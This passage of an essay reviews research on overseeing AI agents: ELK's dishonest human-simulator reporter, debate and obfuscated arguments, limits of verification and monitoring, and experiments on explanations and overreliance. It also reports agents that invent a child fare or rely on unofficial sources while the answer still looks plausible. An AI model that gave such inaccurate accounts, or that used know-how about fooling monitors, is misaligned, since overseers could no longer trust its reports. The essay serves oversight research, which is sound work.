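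An overseer who knows less than an agent could still judge its actions if the agent reliably reported what it knew. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to do this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that operates a vault's many devices to protect a diamond from thieves. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted footage people would rate as good. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the footage. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with somebody tampering with the camera, can produce footage that looks perfect.

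Watching the video, however carefully, will not reveal such tampering. But the predictor must represent the tampering internally, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The problem is therefore to extract that evidence from the model.

One method is to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading:

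| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a score for how far its answers are from the ones people gave. In the training cases people answered correctly, so for every case x,

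translator(x) = truth(x) = human answer(x) = simulator(x)

Both reporters therefore have the same loss, so the training data can't favour the honest one. If people mislabel some cases, the data favour the simulator. Suppose they mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases. A perfect translator's correct answers on those 100 count as errors, while a perfect simulator reproduces the wrong labels and has no training error.

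Training might still produce an honest reporter rather than a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible at first sight, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one plausible situation where it failed, however unlikely.

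In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it had a counterexample to each main family of proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening, because the simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table. But a reporter could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random among those that fit the video.

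Another proposal used the fact that a simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, faster each time. A simulator answers that the diamond is gone until the screen moves too fast for the camera to catch, then answers that it is there, whereas a translator's answer doesn't change abruptly. Entrants therefore suggested penalizing large changes in the answer when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. The center replied that the predictor might represent the world in sentences, where adding "not" changes the state slightly but the meaning greatly, so an honest reporter would look more erratic than a dishonest one.

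The Alignment Research Center later turned to a related approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It tries to determine whether the predictor's forecast of a visible diamond is based on the diamond being there or on tampering. A system that could do this would warn people about the case in the second row of the table without answering questions in human language.

Simpler remedies, such as installing more cameras and sensors, may be enough for many current agents. Christiano and colleagues were dissatisfied with this approach mainly because a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them. For the miscounted pizza order, looking at the cart was enough. Eliciting the agent's knowledge might not have helped, because the agent may have believed its own log, and even a perfectly honest reporter can pass on only what the model represents, including its mistakes.

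### Is checking easier than doing?

Oversight by someone who knows less than the agent would be much more promising if checking work were generally easier than doing it. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but a user can soon tell whether it works.

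Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is, roughly, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe P and NP are different, which would mean some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that these examples are a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than generating one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a number and ends, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

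A common reply is that an overseer doesn't need to be able to check everything. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved mathematical problem, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Safety depends on whether an agent can easily produce something bad that the overseer can't distinguish from something good. Another reply is that the claim only compares checking with building. A buyer may miss a hidden flaw in a refrigerator, but would still find it easier to notice flaws than to build a better refrigerator.

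The objectors accept that some properties are easy to check, but doubt that these include all the important ones. For example, a client who outsources part of an app receives a large amount of code. Tools can prove that the code meets a specification, but writing an exact specification can take as much work as writing the code. The author can also keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to follow whatever the author chose.

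The disagreement is smaller for a particular claim than for tasks in general. An agent that returns five tuna appetizers claims that each recipe is on the site, which the overseer can check by opening five links. It also implies that there isn't a sixth, and no single page can confirm that. A short piece of evidence can often settle a claim that something exists, but usually not a claim that nothing is missing, such as "this is the cheapest ticket" or "this code has no security holes". An explanation helps most when checking it is much quicker than repeating the search.

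Another model can help people check an agent's work. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. If a second model points out a possible bug, a person only has to decide whether it really is one, which is much easier. But when the second model reports no bugs, that is weaker evidence, because it may have missed some. If it finds 10 of 12 bugs and the developer fixes those, two remain, and the developer doesn't know where they are.

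### Debate

In debate, two AI systems take turns defending different answers to the same question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards only the winner, which gives each system a reason to find every error it can in the other's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

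In the recipe example, one system claims that the list of five is complete. The judge can't easily confirm this, but the second system wins at once by producing a sixth recipe. If the second system is good at searching and has every incentive to look, its failure to produce one is evidence that the list is complete. The judge has to check one page at most.

A judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation in a similar way. Suppose the two systems disagree about the result of 1,000 steps. The judge asks each for the value at step 500. If the values match, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this on the disputed half narrows the disagreement to a single step after about ten questions, and the judge can check that step by hand.

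The formal basis is a comparison with complexity classes. With one system and no opponent, a judge J who can only make quick checks can settle questions in NP, where some piece of evidence a exists such that J accepts it. A debate instead has the form

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … J(q, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the a's are one side's statements and the b's are the other's. The formula means that one side can open with a statement that lets it answer whatever the opponent replies, and so on, until the judge accepts. If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and researchers widely believe it is much larger.

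Debate's assumptions are demanding, because real systems don't play perfectly and a person is less dependable than a mathematical function. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano doubted that debate would work if the judge had to handle arbitrarily complicated inputs, which might lead people to behave badly. He imagined limiting the judge to inputs simple enough to handle sensibly. A very persuasive debater might also find arguments that convince people for reasons unrelated to the truth.

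A more specific problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater divides a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows there is an error but can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a variant, prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They proved that an honest debater can win without the estimator having to locate a hidden flaw if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Whether the arguments behind an agent's work are usually stable is an open empirical question.

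The best-known debate trials with human judges used questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This accuracy gives a judge a reliabilist justification for believing the winner, at least on questions of the same kind.

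The setup of those trials favoured debate, because the debaters could quote from the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The judge therefore had some evidence that didn't depend on either debater's word. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, debate again did better than a single consultant. But its advantage over letting the judge answer directly was clearest when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results were mixed on other tasks. If the judge can open the page that a debater cites, claims about an agent's work on a website can be checked much as the story quotations were, but this may not settle a dispute about what the page showed yesterday.

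### What a proof could cover

Debate and elicitation give the overseer good grounds for a belief, but not certainty. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) argues that no general method can prove in advance that an agent will follow the rules.

Jilk models an agent as a program that alternates between receiving an input and choosing an action. Each history of inputs and actions is either good or bad. He requires that some histories are bad, and that an agent with a good history always has a next action that keeps it good. Verifying an agent means establishing that it chooses such an action after every good history. Rice's theorem, from computer science, implies that no procedure can decide this correctly for every agent. Jilk calls the result unsurprising, since computer scientists already knew that verification in general is undecidable.

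*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why no general procedure can verify whether an agent will keep its assigned goal. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that runs P in the background, one step at a time. The agent pursues its assigned goal while P is running and switches to another goal if P stops, so it keeps its assigned goal forever only if P never stops. A procedure that could verify this for every agent could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which no procedure can do.

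The theorem leaves several options open. One is to prove that a particular agent follows a rule. This is easy for an agent that never acts. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. There are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. For a complicated agent that learns, a proof would be extremely hard, and developers would need a new one after every change to the software.

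Jilk finds it more practical to check each action just before the agent takes it. He calls the component that does this a deontological governor, because it applies rules to actions. If a computer can decide whether an action follows the rules, the governor is fairly simple to build and doesn't need to change whenever the agent does. For the aquarium, a governor could block every payment and every form submission. The governor also has to stop the agent from tampering with it.

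But following a rule about actions doesn't guarantee good results. Jilk separates an agent's intentions, its actions and their consequences. He imagines developers giving an agent an inner component that can output only "good" or "bad", and building it to always output "good". They could easily prove that this component always intends well, but the proof wouldn't show what the rest of the agent does. More realistic designs have a milder form of the same problem. A proof that a shopping agent never decides to buy anything doesn't cover the case where it clicks a button labelled "Continue" and the website places an order.

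To extend the proof to consequences, developers would need an accurate model of the world. Even a clear rule like "never kill a human" requires the agent to represent what counts as killing, and no list of ways to kill will be complete. Jilk concludes that nobody can prove that a general AI system will have good outcomes, and that people should stop talking about guarantees. He allows that the same techniques can work in a narrow and regular domain. His argument against certainty is convincing, but it gives little reason to doubt that an overseer can get good evidence about one task. The undecidability result covers all possible agents and everything they might ever do, whereas an overseer usually needs to assess one agent's completed run.

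### Reference information from outside the system

The record of a finished run may not be enough to judge it. Li and colleagues prove that if two possible runs leave the same record, but the agent kept to its goal in only one, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. A display generated only from the record has the same limit for the same reason, and adding more monitors that read that record doesn't help, however capable they are.

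One example from Li and colleagues is a coding agent whose job is to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. If the alias points to service B instead, and B sends back the same responses, the agent's instructions, commands and log are identical in both cases. The overseer needs authenticated information about which service received the update. They call this reference information, and they call the point where it enters the system an anchor.

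References in a scientific paper are another example. An entry with authors, a title and a year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search the literature to check. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found that about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a nonexistent work in early 2026. A reader who assumed that every paper's references were real would be right about 99.6% of papers but would miss every invented reference.

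The proof rules out a monitor that is always right, but a record can still be strong evidence. The proof also applies only if two such runs are really possible, which Li and colleagues acknowledge has to be established for each deployment. In the alias example, the problem would disappear if the network reported the authenticated identity of each service, because the two runs would then leave different records.

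The mathematics doesn't require a person to do the checking, though their title may suggest it does by calling human judgment a structural requirement. A program can search a library catalogue or compare the identity of a service, so long as the information comes from outside the agent's record. Li and colleagues reserve for people the role of setting and revising the standard for success, because they assume that the system serves human purposes. For the aquarium, a program could fetch the official fares, but only the family can decide whether to compare prices for weekends or weekdays.

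### What remains possible for bounded tasks

These limits are least severe when a task is short, its permissions are narrow and the facts are available from other sources. The undecidability proof in *The Ineliminable Anchor* depends on an unlimited future. For any fixed number of steps, a checker could simulate the system and see what it does, if it also knew how the environment would respond. Live websites make those responses hard to predict, but after the run the overseer has only one history to examine. In the aquarium task, the overseer can settle most doubts by checking the official fares, the agent's permissions and the family's circumstances.

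Longer tasks need checks along the way, and Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart these can be. They divide a task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were. A stretch of L units is then entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest allowed stretch is

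L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, checks can be 13 units apart. Raising p to 0.99 extends this to 68 units, while keeping p at 0.95 and raising τ to 0.9 reduces it to 2. Checks should also come before any action that the agent can't undo, wherever that falls.

The formula says nothing about how good the checks are. Let q be the probability that a check finds and corrects an error in the stretch before it. In Li and colleagues' example, a task of 100 units has eight checks, and q is 0.99. The probability that at least one check leaves an error behind is then at most

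1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ)q]⁸ ≈ 3.8%

with p = 0.95 and L = 13. A value of 0.99 is very optimistic for a person reading a trace. If q is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the upper limit rises to about 82%, so the model no longer offers much assurance. It also assumes that a check never turns correct work into incorrect work, which human reviewers sometimes do. Li and colleagues therefore want organizations to measure q in the arrangement they actually use, with the same people and tools, and against a reference standard that shows which runs contained errors.

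## Experiments on explanations of AI advice

Most evidence on how well people catch an AI system's errors comes from a simpler setting than an agent's task. The system recommends an answer to one question, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision without a long trace to read. People who struggle to judge a single recommendation will probably find it harder to judge a run of a hundred steps.

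Researchers expected explanations to help people tell good AI recommendations from bad ones. In many experiments, explanations made no difference or made people more willing to accept wrong answers, but in a few they improved people's decisions. To account for these mixed results, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They measured success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

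### Checking a route through a maze

Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes". To check that answer alone, the person would have to solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A valid route proves that the answer is right. If the route is invalid, another may still exist, so the person still has to search the maze.

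The highlighted route resembles a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that allows a "yes" answer to a problem in NP to be checked quickly. Fok and Weld give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can require an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The comparison is loose because a computer can also solve a maze quickly, but following a route is much less work for a person than finding one.

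Even a check that works in only one direction can be valuable. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. If the person recognizes every correct answer from the AI and solves the other questions unaided, then

P(team is right) = a + (1 − a)h

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help, if they could recognize its correct answers and were still right 80% of the time on the images it gets wrong. If they couldn't recognize its correct answers, such inaccurate advice would be useless.

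The most common explanations in these experiments highlight the words or features that influenced the AI, and they seldom work like a certificate. Suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but they can't settle the review's overall tone, and the reader has to read the rest to find that it ends by calling the film terrible. A highlight can settle a question that one sentence is enough to answer, such as where Einstein was born, if the sentence comes from a trusted encyclopedia and gives his birthplace as Ulm.

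Highlighting the parts of the input that an AI relied on can sometimes expose an obvious error, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and it can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could let anyone verify the answer when the AI gives it.

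Verifiability also comes in degrees. Fok and Weld expect that a maze route with its last tenth missing would still save enough work to be useful. For a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest, they predict that highlighting one route wouldn't help much, but that highlighting the shortest route to each exit would. Both conjectures are untested. In the second case, a person could easily compare the lengths of the three highlighted routes, but would still have to trust that no shorter route to any of the exits exists.

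The thesis has a precedent in research on human groups. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group working on a mathematical problem needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it and the others knew enough to recognize the solution. An overseer needs such knowledge too. For example, a highlighted route helps only someone who knows that routes can't cross walls.

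### Highlights when people and AI are equally good

In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. The advice helped, but people would have done better by always following it.

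*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, a level they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

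On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than either alone, and explanations again gave no significant benefit. Explanations written by a person didn't help either.

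The average combines opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a loss of about five percentage points on its wrong answers cancels a gain of one point on its correct ones, since 0.84 × 1 = 0.16 × 5.25. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

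The AI in this experiment used RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, so its 65% score on logic questions doesn't indicate what a current model can do. The finding that a convincing explanation can support a wrong answer concerns people, so it may well be less outdated.

### Sorting 29 results

Fok and Weld tested their thesis by sorting published results into a table with 29 rows, some from the same paper.

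| Did the explanation allow verification? | Was performance complementary? | Rows | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting income or reoffending, detecting fake reviews |
| No | Yes, but the gain could not be credited to the explanation | 3 | Judging the tone of reviews, logic questions, classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions about long texts |

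The fit is perfect, and much too close to be chance. But Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were public. Deciding whether an explanation allows verification takes judgment, especially if verifiability comes in degrees, and they could easily have judged more generously where an experiment had succeeded. Both also worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which supplies two of the rows. Ratings from people who didn't know the results would be a much stronger test.

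Some entries are also open to question. Fok and Weld count a 2019 experiment on quiz questions as complementary, but Bansal and colleagues had listed what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI would have done better alone. The table also omits a relevant 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, cited by Lumbroso, in which explanations that showed similar examples led to complementary performance. Fok and Weld mention it in their text as a case where explanations revealed glaring errors, which suggests that an explanation can help people without letting them verify the answer.

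The experiments in the table also used different kinds of tasks, which might account for much of the pattern. Mazes and trivia have definite answers that a person can recognize, but predictions about income or crime don't. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only how easy the explanation is to check.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to choose which of a maze's four exits was the true one. In most conditions, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so the explanation always contained evidence of the error.

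In the first experiment, the route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, which were 50 squares wide. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking the route, so the explanation saves little work there, but it saves a lot in a large maze.

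The second experiment presented the same route in words, such as "left, up, right". On medium and large mazes, people who read these directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn on the maze. An exploratory analysis showed no difference between written directions and no explanation. People could find an error using either form, but the written one took much more work to follow. In a third, small experiment, the part of the route beyond the wall was blue, which made the mistake obvious. None of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer.

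Payment mattered too. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Their choice can be written as a rule for when checking pays:

P(AI is wrong) × gain from catching the error > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller. A person who skips a check worth a fifth of a cent may be acting sensibly, even though skipping it produces overreliance.

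These experiments support the thesis better than the table does, because they varied the explanation within one task, but their main measure was overreliance. In an exploratory analysis, people were more accurate on large mazes when they saw routes than when they saw only the AI's suggestion. Beating that baseline is a lower standard than complementary performance. The mazes were also unusually easy to check. If an agent makes up a child fare, its explanation may contain no error as visible as a route crossing a wall.

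### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the explanation, not its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs cognitive forcing.

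The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the benefit on those questions was significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Cognitive forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. People tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they liked and trusted more, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily choose one that makes people more likely to err in those cases.

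The experiment also complicates Fok and Weld's thesis. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, and the AI's errors came from overlooking the one highest in carbohydrates. People could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, and those without the AI picked out that ingredient about half the time. So most people can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen and they are able to use it.

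These figures also indicate how much an approval is worth as evidence. Let x be the share of right choices that people made when the AI was right and they saw its advice immediately. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions,

0.75x + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56

which gives x = 0.72. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the same ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. By Bayes' rule, their agreement raises the odds that the AI is right from 3 to 3 × 0.72 / 0.64 ≈ 3.4, or from a probability of 75% to 77%. With cognitive forcing, where agreement with wrong advice fell to 48%, the same calculation gives about 81%. The figures are averages from a statistical model, so this is only approximate, but an auditor who learned that such a person had approved an answer would have learned very little.

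### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer even when no one asks for them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with observations of 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources and treated contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable.

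Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Its responses, which came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, contained either a right or a wrong answer. Each response appeared with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

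The result for sources fits Fok and Weld's thesis well, because a link leads to evidence outside the model. For example, someone who doubts Theta's answer about whether collecting rainwater is legal can read the law. A link is useful only if it leads somewhere relevant and the person opens it. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people rarely clicked the links. Language models also sometimes cite sources that are inaccurate or don't exist.

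People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader can notice a contradiction without consulting another source, but a wrong explanation that is fluent and consistent gives no such warning. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions occurred naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

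Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked anything. The models behind Theta's responses are no longer current, but people still get answers with explanations and links.

### What happens on average

Single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have also pooled the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

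g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

The average results differed depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both on average, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One of the experiments shows this pattern across two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone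 and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

This is discouraging for anyone who oversees an agent that is better at the task than they are. But in nearly all of these experiments, the AI made a complete recommendation and the person made the final decision. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but too uncertain to count as evidence of a real gain.

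In a newer analysis covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The older result therefore also holds for language models, at least in the experiments that journals and conferences have published so far.

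This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, and it doesn't show that explanations helped anyone verify an answer. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that makes people copy the AI's answers more often will raise their scores. To test Fok and Weld's thesis, the analysis would have to compare explanations that people could check with explanations they couldn't.

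AI agents found the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, read them and extracted the numbers. When a second AI system checked the numbers from 30 papers, it found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. This result is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten, by the formula for clean audits, (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, even if the second system would have noticed every mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples themselves, but say larger, independent audits are needed.

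### When relying on the AI is appropriate

Researchers often say that explanations should produce "appropriate reliance", but the phrase has two meanings. In Fok and Weld's terms, outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The experiments above measured overreliance this way. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the AI's answer because the AI can be expected to do better than they would.

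The outcome-graded and strategy-graded standards can give different results. Suppose a lender receives two identical loan applications, and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the AI's advice was appropriate for the first borrower and inappropriate for the second under the outcome-graded standard, although the lender could not tell them apart. Both decisions get the same grade under the strategy-graded standard. This is closer to justified belief, since a person can have good grounds for accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong.

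Outcome-graded reliance is also a poor measure of how well a team performs. If two people could both perfectly recognize the correct answers of the earlier AI, which is right about only 10% of images, their reliance on it would be equally good. But if one were right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%, their accuracy with the AI's help would be 82% and 55%.

The strategy-graded standard depends on what information the person uses. Someone who looks only at past accuracy will always follow whichever has been more accurate, the AI or themselves, so they can never do better than both. Someone who also considers the particular case may do better, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The person might also consider the AI's answer. If an AI rarely gives a false "yes", it makes sense to accept its "yes" answers and examine the rest.

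Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, which does seem fairer to the person making the decision. But it is incomplete for an overseer, because it only compares the AI's judgment with the person's own, and an overseer can also spend time or money on a check. For example, an agent may well know better than its user which database records are obsolete, but that isn't a sufficient reason to let it delete them without review.

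### Explanations for debugging and audit

Fok and Weld limit their thesis to decisions about individual cases, and accept that explanations have other uses. A developer may want to know why a model fails, and an auditor may need to establish whether it complies with a law or a company's policy. For example, a developer who sees a highlight on the snow in the image classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies can infer that it will probably fail on huskies in winter, even though the highlight doesn't verify that the animal in a particular photograph is a wolf.

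An explanation can help someone verify one answer without describing how the AI reached it. For example, a valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the route afterwards. But a developer who wants to predict future failures needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes how the AI actually reached its answer. Whether agents' stated reasons are faithful is a separate empirical question.

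An auditor can use an explanation the way a developer does. An auditor who learns that the aquarium agent fills in missing fares with estimates knows which other runs to check, although this doesn't show whether a particular total is wrong.

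## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

Few experiments have had people check an agent's whole run instead of a single recommendation, and most of them are small and recent. The three most detailed appeared in 2026; two used web agents and one a coding agent.

### Overseeing an agent while it works

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out the aquarium saving. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or start again, so the results measure what the person and the agent achieved together.

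The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list, and ten of twelve at the aquarium question. The marking was lenient. Four incomplete recipe lists counted as acceptable, and the agent's default choices on the aquarium question counted as right unless the participant had asked for something else.

Noticing an error did not always lead to the right answer. In the six aquarium attempts where the agent estimated the child fare, three people noticed, but none of them found the correct saving. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the time. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

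Many participants looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. This can catch an absurd total, but not a fare the agent invented if the answer still looks plausible.

### Three summaries of a finished run

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so for the second study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

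- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A checklist set out the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met according to its trace. Below them came the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each kind of summary, and could always open the full trace.

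| | Flowchart | Text with citations | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers that people judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

The first row is only weak evidence that the checklist works better, because its percentages represent just 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. If the judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the flowchart and the checklist would run from about −2 to 54 percentage points. The tasks also differed between summaries. The wrong answers shown with the flowchart concerned hiking trails and a dog genome, while those shown with the checklist concerned gyms and may have been easier to spot.

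### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they might have done the task in a similar way.

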